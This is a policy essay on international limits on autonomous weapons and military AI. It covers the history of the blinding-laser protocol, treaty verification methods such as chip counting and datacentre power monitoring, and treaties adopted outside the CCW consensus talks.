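Sweden proposed a ban on blinding lasers at the 1970s talks that produced the CCW, but other governments turned it down. Watts (2015) recounts in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War* that governments disagreed about whether blinding a soldier causes unnecessary suffering, given that killing him is lawful. They also feared that a ban would cover the lasers armies used to measure distances and mark targets.

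Sweden and Switzerland tried again in 1986. Between 1989 and 1991, the ICRC brought doctors, engineers and lawyers together to study the subject. They heard that a beam could burn the tissue of the eye or cause a small explosion inside it, and that medicine could not repair the damage. The ICRC relied on this evidence to persuade officials and did little to shame governments in public.

The United States still resisted a ban on blinding lasers. By 1995 its army was developing at least ten laser systems, although most seem to have been meant to disable sights and sensors. A Chinese company was also showing a laser weapon at arms fairs. But a few weeks before the CCW's review conference in Vienna, the Pentagon adopted a policy against lasers designed to blind people permanently. That autumn it also cancelled a rifle-mounted laser.

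In the debate over wording, France and Germany wanted to prohibit deliberate blinding as a method of war, whatever laser a soldier used. Britain and the United States would accept only a ban on weapons made to blind. The two sides reached agreement in a closed meeting, largely on American terms, and the conference adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995. It covers lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, so using a range-finder or aiming a beam at a tank's sensors does not violate it, even if the laser blinds a soldier.

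Watts thinks the ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept because a laser, like a rifle, needs a clear line of sight, so it could not reach any enemy that other weapons couldn't. Scharre and Lamberth add that armies may still use dazzlers, which blind people temporarily and give much the same benefit. The ban has no inspections, and no army has made blinding lasers part of its regular equipment. The United States formally consented to the protocol only in 2009, but had followed its own similar rule since 1995. In 2015 Watts counted 104 parties and listed South Korea, Iran and North Korea among the states that had not joined.

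Critics find the ban on blinding lasers illogical. Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?* points out that the law forbids a laser that blinds a person but permits one that burns him to death. Another Just Security article argues that medical progress is undermining the claim that such blindness is permanent. Both criticisms are fair, but armies can still respect an arbitrary limit if they know what it forbids and lose little by obeying it.

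In 1994, after two decades of American resistance and with several programmes active, an observer would probably have predicted a refusal. A long record of opposition, such as the American one on autonomous weapons since 2018, therefore does not rule out a sudden change. But the text had changed along with the American position, and by October 1995 it prohibited almost nothing the Pentagon still wanted.

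### How far the laser comparison goes

In 2015 Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* presented the laser protocol to CCW delegates as a model for banning autonomous weapons, because governments had used the same forum to ban blinding lasers before armies fielded them. Within weeks, Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the comparison ignored crucial differences between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons.

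Under the definition most diplomats now use, the Israeli Harpy and the automatic guns on warships had been fully autonomous weapons for decades when Human Rights Watch wrote that such weapons did not exist yet. Governments were therefore being asked to give up a kind of weapon that some of their forces already depended on.

The harm from autonomous weapons is also harder to picture than the harm from blinding lasers. Everyone fears blindness, and doctors can trace it to the laser. An autonomous drone kills with the same explosive as a piloted one, so its victims' injuries look the same. Critics object to how the decision to kill was made, which a photograph cannot show. Autonomy is also a function that engineers can add to almost any weapon, sometimes years after an army has bought it, whereas a blinding laser is a distinct device.

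The 1995 laser ban is a better precedent for a narrow ban than for a general duty of human control. China's proposed ban on autonomous weapons closely resembles it, because both cover only weapons that few commanders want. If the states with large AI budgets acted as they did in 1995, they might refuse such a ban for years and then accept it late in the talks. Their ratification would then be weak evidence of whether they would accept a limit that made them give up something they valued.

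### Military value

Scharre and Lamberth divide the conditions for successful arms control into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how horrific a weapon is relative to its military usefulness, and usefulness matters more. Governments have banned gas but kept nuclear weapons, which are far worse in humanitarian terms, because nuclear weapons can decide a war.

Watts distinguishes a weapon's power to win a war from its ability to reach enemies that other weapons cannot. Autonomous drones offer that reach because they can keep attacking when jamming cuts the radio link. A ban is also less likely because the drones cause ordinary wounds, and Watts finds that governments more readily prohibit weapons whose injuries military doctors cannot treat.

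Watts (2016) applied this model in *Autonomous weapons* and concluded that a ban or a widely ratified rule was unlikely in the near future, mainly because nobody knew how effective the weapons would be. Ten years later, armies know more, and the lessons from Ukraine probably make them less willing to give up the weapons. In *Regulating Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Casey-Maslen (2021) called a ban premature because it was unclear whether the weapons would reduce or increase civilian deaths. He also called it destined to fail because most major powers were determined to field them. The second reason is stronger. Governments banned blinding lasers with very little battlefield evidence, so a lack of evidence alone does not prevent a treaty.

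Some AI weapons are more useful than others. Large spenders could give up a weapon that their own side cannot predict or call back without losing much, because it endangers that side. A drone that reliably finds tanks under jamming would be harder to give up, and most of the money is going into weapons more like this drone.

Military AI as a whole does not meet this condition. Scharre and Lamberth compare a pledge of "no AI" to a promise in the late nineteenth century to fight without industrialisation. Governments of that period did limit individual products of industry, such as exploding bullets, without limiting chemistry. The equivalent now would be a limit on one use of AI, such as in decisions to launch nuclear weapons, where the few minutes saved may not be worth the added risk of a mistake. But five nuclear-armed UN members with large budgets voted against even a request for such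 a limit in 2025, so low military value does not guarantee agreement.

### A clear line

During the Second World War, Britain and Germany bombed each other's cities but did not use poison gas against each other. The economist Thomas Schelling attributed this to the simplicity of the rule "no gas". Each side could follow it without negotiating, whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. Scharre and Lamberth likewise find that, across their cases, complete bans have mostly lasted, while rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances have mostly collapsed in war.

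Treaties of the 1930s required a submarine to warn a merchant ship before sinking it and to get the crew to safety. But submarines depend on hiding, and one that surfaced to give a warning exposed itself to ramming and gunfire. The merchant ship could also radio the submarine's position to the nearest warship. Germany ordered its crews to obey the rules in September 1939 but began loosening those orders within weeks. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

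The rules on use in the two-tier proposal could fail in the same way. Requiring an operator to supervise a drone by radio would remove its advantage under jamming, just as requiring submarines to surface removed their advantage. Armies should be more likely to obey limits on area and duration, because a commander can set them before launch and gives up less by doing so. But these limits are matters of degree, so an army that has agreed to a two-hour limit may still find a reason to extend it to three.

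*The Case for Regulating Fully Autonomous Weapons* argues for rules on use rather than a ban, on the ground that the United States, China and Russia are more likely to comply with them. Its model is the CCW's rules on landmines, which Scharre and Lamberth call "a miserable failure". Both views could be right, since large spenders may well sign rules on use more readily than a ban and also break them more readily in a war. Anyone drafting a treaty would then have to choose between more signatures and a limit that lasts.

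Complicated rules did work for years in the missile treaties between Washington and Moscow, but those treaties had only two parties and applied in peacetime. Autonomous weapons have many makers, and rules on them matter most in war.

Drafting a complete ban is difficult too. In 1899 governments banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Scharre and Lamberth therefore advise negotiators to define a new weapon by its purpose and leave out technical details, as the laser protocol does. But a drone's purpose may depend on a software setting that its owner can change. Negotiators could instead require human control over every weapon without prohibiting any category. Sauer, in *Stepping back from the brink*, considers such a requirement hard to achieve in the CCW but feasible. The requirement would avoid the argument about which machines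 count as autonomous, but it would create a new one about how much control is enough.

The line is even harder to draw for military AI in general. Software that sorts photographs for an intelligence officer becomes part of an attack, without any change to its code, when someone forwards the results to an artillery unit.

### Reciprocity and verification

No court or police force can make a major power keep an arms treaty. According to Scharre and Lamberth, armies at war hold back mostly because they fear the enemy will reply in kind. Nazi Germany and Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria both used gas to murder people who could not retaliate.

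Fear of retaliation could restrain the United States and China, since each could answer the other's autonomous weapons with its own. It would do little to restrain an army fighting a much weaker enemy. The ability to retaliate does not always produce restraint either. Russia and Ukraine can each answer the other's drones, and so far both have kept building more capable ones.

Reciprocity also requires each side to know when the other has broken the rule. Soldiers soon notice gas, but they cannot tell from a wrecked drone whether a person approved its last attack, so an army might retaliate for a violation that never happened. A similar misunderstanding ended the restraint on bombing cities. On 24 August 1940, German crews got lost at night and bombed central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in return, Hitler promised to destroy British cities, and the London Blitz followed. A software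 fault that sent a drone against a forbidden target could have the same effect, because the victims would have little reason to believe it was an accident.

Formal inspections are rarer than the debate about AI might suggest. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear agreements since 1945 that require verification: the Chemical Weapons Convention and an abandoned treaty on conventional forces in Europe. The laser protocol has worked without inspections because a state would gain so little by cheating. The biological convention also lacked inspectors, but the Soviet leadership evidently thought cheating was worthwhile. The need for checks therefore rises with the value of the weapon. Autonomous weapons are valuable and their software is hard to see, which makes them a harder case than lasers or battleships. Much other military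 AI runs only in data centres, where rivals could not observe it even in use.

The number of states that must agree also matters. In 1967, a ban on nuclear weapons in orbit needed only two governments to be effective, because no others could put one there. An agreement on military AI among the nine military powers compared earlier would leave out Ukraine and Iran, which both make attack drones in large numbers.

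### An advantage already secured

Leading powers accept limits more easily once they have what they need. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons and barred its other members from building any. The United States signed the comprehensive nuclear test ban after more than a thousand tests, when it could increasingly rely on computers to maintain its arsenal. In 1922 the main naval powers fixed the ratios between their fleets of large warships, allowing Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan resented the ratio and left the system after 14 years.

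Watts warns that powerful states have often tried to prolong a military lead through law and have seldom succeeded. His earliest case is the Church's 1139 ban on the crossbow, which he reads as an attempt to protect mounted noblemen from a weapon that could defeat them. Armies adopted the crossbow anyway. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the main exception. It offered states that gave up the bomb inspections of their neighbours, help with civilian nuclear power and, for many, the protection of a nuclear-armed ally. India, Pakistan and Israel did not consider this enough and never joined.

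No country leads in autonomous weapons as clearly as five states led in nuclear weapons in 1968. A small drone needs a cheap airframe, commercial chips and software that many countries can write. A treaty would therefore preserve little advantage for the leaders, and countries that expect to catch up have little reason to accept permanent second place.

The condition fits military AI in general better, because the largest models need computing power that few countries have. The United States could in theory propose limits that preserved its lead. But it can also protect that lead by restricting exports, which constrains other countries but not its own forces. Scharre and Lamberth cite the controls Washington placed in 2020 on American chipmaking equipment, which cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan. While such restrictions work, the United States has less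 to gain from a treaty. They can also drive the excluded country to build its own industry, and the United States would then have a smaller lead to bargain with in any later negotiation.

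## How limits on military AI could be checked

A government may be willing to give up autonomous weapons if its rivals do the same, but still refuse a treaty because it cannot tell whether they would comply. At the talks in Geneva, its refusal looks the same as that of a government that wants the weapons regardless of what its rivals do. Better ways of checking compliance could persuade the first government to sign, but not the second.

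### What inspectors learn besides compliance

States rarely agree to limit arms, and fear of cheating only partly explains why. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that a state can prove it is not arming by letting its rival look. With enough access, the rival would notice any cheating at once, so neither side would need to trust the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse this access because inspectors would see other things too. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns where its radars and fuel tanks are.

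For an agreement to work, checks must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Sometimes satellites and spies can gather enough from outside that neither side has to admit inspectors. When they cannot, and one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely allow, the two will not reach an agreement, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

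In Coe and Vaynman's model, an agreement without inspectors can last only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in one period, and τ is the chance that the rival detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by keeping the agreement, G is what a successful cheat gains compared with being punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ is the weight that governments give to the next period. With invented values of δ = 0.9, S = 1.5, G = 6.5 and k = 0.1, the rival must detect at least 29 per cent of attempts if a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success per period, and 74 per cent if that chance is 20 per cent. Weapons that can be built or converted quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

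Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have revealed how low its military stocks had fallen, which might have made France doubt Britain's promise to defend it. The naval powers could still limit large warships because spies could count them.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to fear that the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The United States did reportedly infiltrate the UN inspectorate.

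The United States and the Soviet Union found a way around this problem in 1987, when they agreed to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States had first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", but then realised that it could not accept them in its own factories. It settled for less access and devised a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was of the banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles.

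Uppsala University (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing that verification needs mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability, and that this moment has passed. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026 without a successor. But the 1987 case suggests well-designed inspections can make up for some missing trust. Soviet leaders changed their minds partly because they decided their generals were mostly hiding incompetence.

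### Why AI is harder to inspect than a missile

The security risk of an inspection depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examined 24 weapon technologies, asking how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and how widely armies and the economy use each technology. Wide use makes inspection riskier because an inspector who looks at one item learns about many others.

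| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell from civilian goods** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: agreements, at first without inspectors | Warships and aircraft: agreements with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell from civilian goods** | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections | Drones since 2006, cyber weapons, satellites since 1970: almost no agreements |

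Vaynman and Volpe call the last group the "dead zone". American and Soviet negotiators tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban weapons that destroy satellites. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it, and the Soviets wanted the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled such questions, but the Americans would not let Soviet inspectors near their most secret satellites.

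AI seems to belong in the same group, because inspection thorough enough to reassure a rival would give it most of what it needs to defeat the weapon. The same image-recognition code can serve a farm robot or a missile, so an inspector would have to examine the code, the trained model and perhaps the training data. Those would reveal the model's weaknesses, such as a paint pattern that it mistakes for forest. An enemy that knew the pattern could hide from every drone using the model, including types that the treaty allows.

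Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face insurmountable challenges. This extrapolates from their data, which exclude any technology that only improves other weapons, which is what much military AI does. The conclusion is also too broad, because "AI" covers activities that differ greatly in how visible they are.

| What to check | Evidence | Easiest way to cheat | Secrets an inspector would learn |
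|---|---|---|---|
| Training of large models | Chips, electricity use, records of computing jobs | Train in an undeclared building or split the work among several | Model designs, data, other customers' work |
| A weapon's hardware | Sensors, radios, processors, numbers built | Install a powerful processor and say it is for navigation | Range, suppliers, resistance to jamming |
| A weapon's software | Code, trained models, behaviour in tests | Show one version and load another afterwards | How to fool or jam the weapon |
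| An attack | Wreckage, witnesses, records of orders and sensor data | Falsify the record, or have an operator approve targets without looking | Tactics, positions, sources of intelligence |

Inspecting a weapon's hardware can show what the weapon is unable to do. A drone without a camera or another sensor cannot find a tank by itself, and one without a radio receiver cannot wait for an operator's approval. But many modern supervised drones carry all the hardware they would need to attack without that approval.

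### How an update removes the operator

Suppose a supervised drone's software spots a vehicle on camera, compares it with stored examples, radios a picture to the operator and waits for approval before attacking. An engineer can make the drone autonomous by replacing the wait with a rule to attack whenever the software calculates at least a 90 per cent probability that the vehicle is a tank. A less obvious change would be to treat ten seconds without a radio signal as approval. Neither change alters the drone's appearance, and an army could load the new software into thousands of drones in a day.

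Some weapons can switch to AI control without an update. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, note that a drone built to crash into its target may switch between human approval and AI control depending on the mission. They would therefore apply extra oversight to any system that needs machine learning to work and helps to decide on lethal force, whether or not a person supervises it. This would avoid disputes over which mode a weapon uses, but there would be far more to inspect because the rule would also cover software that only advises officers.

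The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS describes a weapon that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The word "can" arguably covers a drone with a switch for autonomous attack, even if the switch is off. It is less clear whether the word covers a drone that would first need new software.

An inspector could record a digital fingerprint of a drone's approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. A match at a later inspection would prove that the drone had the approved version at that moment, but the owner could load another one after the inspector left. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into military systems, would require a new legal review whenever the system in use differs from the one lawyers examined. It also proposes a physical stop that halts the weapon when a command withdraws its authority.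 A circuit that blocked every attack until a person approved it would be better evidence of supervision than software, but it would also prevent the drone from attacking whenever jamming cut the radio link.

### Counting chips and watching data centres

Most research on checking AI agreements deals with large models, because training them takes thousands of specialised chips. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that governments declare their chips and let inspectors count them and install cameras to check that no chips are moved. Governments could start this at once if they agreed to give inspectors access.

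The operator of each data centre would then declare what its chips had been used for. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs on computers that both sides trusted and compare the results, though Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rivals both trust "a tall order". An inspected data centre would pass if its unexplained chip-hours were too few for a banned training run.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would keep inspectors on site continuously. If they could not establish what a site's chips were doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off. A defence ministry would find this hard to accept, because a dispute over evidence could shut down its intelligence analysis during a crisis. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would let states request inspections of sites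 they suspect, following the model of the inspection system for chemical weapons.

Checks could also be built into the chips themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which security blocks that take up less than 1 per cent of a chip's area count down a permitted amount of computing. No working prototype exists. Ansari rates 20 such mechanisms and finds that those a treaty needs most are the least developed. He argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof, as long as tampering leaves a trace.

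A power meter could detect AI training without anyone having to trust the chip or its owner. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. It detected at least 96 per cent of unconcealed training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent for each five-minute reading. The best of eight concealment methods hid training in up to 73 per cent of readings, but over a whole day the meter still detected at least 87 per cent of runs hidden this way. In small-scale tests, this method required 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result.

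With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per reading, the meter would wrongly flag an innocent data centre about three times a day. Pooling each day's readings cuts the rate to 0.1 per cent per site per day, but inspectors watching 1,000 sites would still get about one false alarm a day. Other machines with a similar rhythm would also set off false alarms, and Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre of this kind.

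*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) recommends combining devices on and near AI chips with whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all of them. The methods that rely on people are closest to being ready for use.

| Method | Readiness | Known errors, costs or limits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips at declared sites | Usable now, given access | Misses undeclared sites | Scher and Thiergart |
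| Secure processor added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test one version | Must withstand tampering by a state | Scher and Thiergart |
| Reporting by the chip itself | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then 4 years to spread | Under 1% of chip area in one design | Ansari |
| Power meter outside the owner's control | Tested in simulation | Finds 96% of unconcealed runs, with 1% false alarms | Kimpson and colleagues |
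| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Depends on how many people know, and their loyalty | Baker and colleagues |

Methods for checking declared sites cannot detect a model being trained at an undeclared one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a data centre must be to escape detection by outsiders. A site with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is visible from space. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 chips has the kind of cooling found on a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

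These estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a 100,000-chip training run on the seabed is possible, but that constant repairs would make it a poor way to cheat. A disused mine would be easier to maintain than a seabed site.

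### Three hundred chips and fifty thousand

Whether a limit on computing would catch a military AI model depends on the model's size. Suppose an army trains an image-recognition model for drones on 300 H100 chips for 30 days, while a laboratory trains a frontier model on 50,000 of them for 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 40 per cent of its maximum, the drone model takes about 3 × 10²³ operations and the frontier model about 1.6 × 10²⁶, or 500 times as many.

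Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits in four proposals: the draft treaty, the plan based on chemical weapons inspections, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* by Aguirre. Some limits apply to the total computing used in a training run and others to the speed of a cluster of chips.

| Proposal | Drone model, 300 chips | Frontier model, 50,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
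| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | Not covered: the ban starts at 10²⁵ operations | Banned |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Allowed but monitored: monitoring starts at 10²², the ban at 10²⁴ | Banned |
| *A Narrow Path* | Run not covered, but the cluster needs a licence | Banned, because the cluster is too fast |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Not covered | Needs a licence |

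All four proposals would ban or license the frontier model, and none would ban the drone model, because they were designed mainly to prevent catastrophes from very powerful AI. A state could therefore obey any of these limits and still train software for autonomous weapons.

The drone model would also be very hard to find. Its 300 chips draw about 0.3 megawatts, and an estimated 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide draw more than 0.1 megawatts. On the order of a million AI chips have no known owner, enough for more than 3,000 such clusters. The army might not need a secret building, because it could train the model in a declared data centre. The training run takes 216,000 chip-hours, which is 0.3 per cent of what a data centre with 100,000 chips provides in a month. Inspectors would need extremely precise records of chip use to detect it. Power readings would probably not reveal it either,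 because Kimpson and colleagues treat a few small training runs in the background as normal.

Negotiators could lower the limit. The draft treaty already provides for monitoring clusters of more than 16 H100 chips, but at that level inspectors would be visiting universities and ordinary companies. Even a limit that low might not be enough, because an army can adapt a published civilian model with far less computing than it takes to train a new one. It can then copy the finished model into any number of drones, which run it on their own small processors.

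A limit on computing is therefore better suited to the largest models, which armed forces might use for intelligence, planning or cyber operations. Few states can train these models, so an agreement would need fewer parties, but those states have the largest budgets and the most to lose from inspection.

### Weapon tests and records of attacks

Inspectors could check the weapons under discussion in Geneva by watching a test. The army would fly a drone towards dummy targets and jam its radio, and the inspectors would see whether it attacked without approval. Like the missile sensor of 1987, the test could reveal this one fact and little else, especially if the inspectors saw only the result and not the picture from the drone's camera.

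Software can detect that it is being tested and behave differently, as Volkswagen's diesel cars did when regulators measured their emissions. Observers would also need proof that the tested version was the one in service. Scher and Thiergart describe how a secure area inside a chip could confirm this for civilian models, but warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. Good results at one test range are also weak evidence of how a weapon behaves elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a model that learned to recognise vehicles in forests and misidentifies them in deserts.

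Armies could keep a record of each attack for later investigation. It would contain the software version, the sensor data, the limits set for the mission, and the time and identity of any human approval. To protect its secrets, an army could keep the record itself and send only a digital fingerprint of it to a neutral body the same day. If investigators later asked about a strike on a school, the army would show them the record, and they could check it against the fingerprint to see whether anyone had changed it.

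This would not prevent an army from entering false data, and the drone might be destroyed before it sent anything. A recorded button press would not prove that an officer had looked at the target, but a series of approvals two seconds apart would be good evidence that nobody had.

### Treaties without inspectors

Many supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons think it could work without inspections. Humanitarian treaties mainly protect civilians and soldiers from cruel or indiscriminate weapons, and a government can decide that a weapon is unacceptable whatever its enemies do. Journalists, doctors and aid workers can report violations, and even states that never joined may avoid a weapon with a bad enough reputation. On this view, waiting for perfect verification gives reluctant governments an excuse to do nothing.

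This argument has some historical support. Vaynman and Volpe count eight technologies, including laser weapons, machine guns and warships, on which states agreed to some limits without inspectors. They suggest that for AI, governments should likewise regulate behaviour, which others can observe, rather than possession of a capability. But other states can then react only after the damage is done.

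All eight technologies were easy to tell from civilian goods, and violations were mostly visible. Limits on autonomous weapons could be harder to check, because the violation may be that no human made the decision, which a witness cannot see. Governments would also have more reason to cheat than they had with blinding lasers, because armies lost little by giving those up.

Negotiators could avoid some of the difficulty of checking software by choosing rules that witnesses can check. A ban on using one type of attack drone in towns, whether or not a person controls it, would need no evidence about software. It would also forbid some careful, supervised attacks, so armies would give up more. Coe and Vaynman describe the same choice in the period between the world wars, when a ban on making any motor vehicles would have been easier to check than a ban on military ones, but would have cost the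 civilian economy too much.

The Geneva drafts have concentrated on responsibility inside each state. In *Box V* (2026), a statement to the expert group in March, Stop Killer Robots welcomed a paragraph under which responsibility and accountability cannot pass to machines, and discussed another that refers to a "chain of human command and control". Such clauses help settle who must answer for an unlawful attack, but not how another government would find out about it. The CCW has no inspectors of its own, and the expert group's final report leaves out the wording on traceable weapons that campaigners had wanted to keep.

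The group could still add a duty to keep records when it drafts the new instrument in 2027 and 2028. A state with a large AI budget might refuse foreign inspectors on security grounds, but it would have less excuse to refuse this duty, because it would hold the records itself until a serious incident. Its response to the proposal would therefore be better evidence of whether it is willing to accept limits than its response to inspections.

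## Agreements outside the consensus talks

Any party to the CCW can still block whatever the convention's expert group drafts by the end of 2028. Governments that do not want to wait, or that expect another veto, can instead adopt a treaty by majority vote, sign voluntary declarations, or leave it to the United States and China to reach an understanding on limits.

### Four treaties that got around a veto

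In May 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban them. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa by the end of 1997 to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, the kind that a person sets off. Austria wrote the first draft, and governments negotiated it in Oslo under rules that let a two-thirds majority adopt the text.

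The United States joined the landmine treaty talks late. It asked for a nine-year delay and an exception for Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North. Under a consensus rule, the other governments would have had to give way or end the talks without a treaty. In Oslo they refused. President Clinton announced that the United States would not sign, and the conference adopted the ban the next day.

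Supporters of three later treaties also changed forum after consensus had failed.

| Treaty | Where consensus had failed | How states adopted it | Which of the nine powers are outside | Their share of world military spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmines, 1997 | CCW, 1996 | Conference in Oslo with a two-thirds rule | United States, China, Russia, India, Israel, South Korea | 58% |
| Cluster munitions, 2008 | CCW, 2006 | Conference of 107 states in Dublin | The same six and Turkey | 59% |
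| Arms trade, 2013 | UN conference, 2013 | General Assembly, 154–3–23 | United States, Russia, India, Israel, Turkey | 46% |
| Nuclear weapons ban, 2017 | Conference on Disarmament, since 1996 | UN conference, 122–1–1 | All nine | 64% |

The last column uses 2025 budgets and counts only the nine military powers compared earlier, so the full share outside each treaty is larger. France and the United Kingdom joined every treaty except the nuclear ban.

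The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to assess arms exports and refuse those that would be used for atrocities, but it bans no weapon. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the text at a UN conference in March 2013, and its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it five days later. Governments could do the same with autonomous weapons if the expert group finished a text in 2028 and one or two states then blocked it. By then, however, the negotiators would have spent two years weakening the text to satisfy those same states.

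Votes on the Arms Trade Treaty poorly predicted which states would accept it. The United States voted for the treaty in 2013 and signed it, but President Trump renounced the signature in 2019. China abstained from the vote but joined the treaty in 2020.

### What changed in the states that stayed out

More than 50 countries have made anti-personnel mines. By the early 2020s about a dozen still made them or kept the option of doing so, all of them outside the treaty. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and some non-members have cut their stocks too. China said in 2014 that it had fewer than five million mines, compared with an earlier outside estimate of 110 million, though part of the difference may be because that estimate was too high.

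Open trade in anti-personnel mines almost stopped for about a quarter of a century. This was only partly because of the Mine Ban Treaty, since the United States had banned its own exports in 1992, five years before the Oslo conference that adopted the treaty. American forces also used hardly any anti-personnel mines in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War. In 2014 President Obama promised to follow most of the treaty's rules everywhere except Korea. President Trump dropped that policy in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022. In 2024 Biden sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which had promised as a treaty member never to acquire any.

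Cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area, have a similar history. Textron, the last American company making them, stopped in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. But in 2017 the Pentagon abandoned a plan to give up its less reliable types, and in 2023 the United States began sending cluster shells to Ukraine. Russia has used both weapons there on a large scale, with no sign that either treaty restrained it.

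The nuclear ban has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. SIPRI estimates that China had about 270 warheads when states adopted the ban in 2017 and about 600 in 2025.

States outside the treaties on mines and cluster munitions also changed their behaviour, but mainly while they had little need of these weapons. This still matters, because most armies are at peace most of the time and the capacity to make a weapon gradually disappears when nobody orders it. The change came partly from companies, because banks and investors did not want to be associated with makers of banned weapons. The same pressure would be harder to apply to autonomous weapons, because much of the software they use is also sold to civilian customers.

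Mines and other explosives left over from fighting killed or injured about 3,500 people in 2013, one of the lowest totals on record. In 2025 they killed or injured at least 6,929, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which blames new use, production and acquisition of mines. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) attributes the rise largely to Myanmar and Syria, which stayed outside the treaty throughout their civil wars. The total includes victims of unexploded shells and bombs, so not all of the rise is due to weapons the treaty bans.

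### Members that left

Lithuania left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the landmine treaty that December, followed by Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was using freely in Ukraine. Ukraine could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. It instead declared its membership suspended, which the treaty does not provide for.

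Five departures are few for a treaty with more than 160 members. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay, and the treaty's practical work continues. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026), a notice from a mine-clearance charity, reports that clearance teams destroyed 115,000 anti-personnel mines in 2025. But the five states that left were among the members with the most reason to think they would need mines, so the treaty failed to restrain them when compliance would have required a sacrifice.

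Those countries would be under similar pressure in a treaty on autonomous weapons that Russia had not joined. Poland already abstained when the General Assembly voted on the subject in December 2025. Countries that left such a treaty could also rearm much faster than those leaving the mine ban treaty. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining the mine ban in 2012 and now has to make or buy new ones, which takes years. A state that left a treaty on autonomous weapons might only need to load new software into the drones it already had.

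### Taking autonomous weapons to a majority vote

The nuclear ban shows how quickly this route can work. In December 2016 the General Assembly voted 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to convene a conference. Delegates negotiated for about four weeks in 2017 and adopted the treaty that July. If the First Committee passed a similar resolution on autonomous weapons in autumn 2027, a treaty could be ready before the CCW's expert group finishes its draft.

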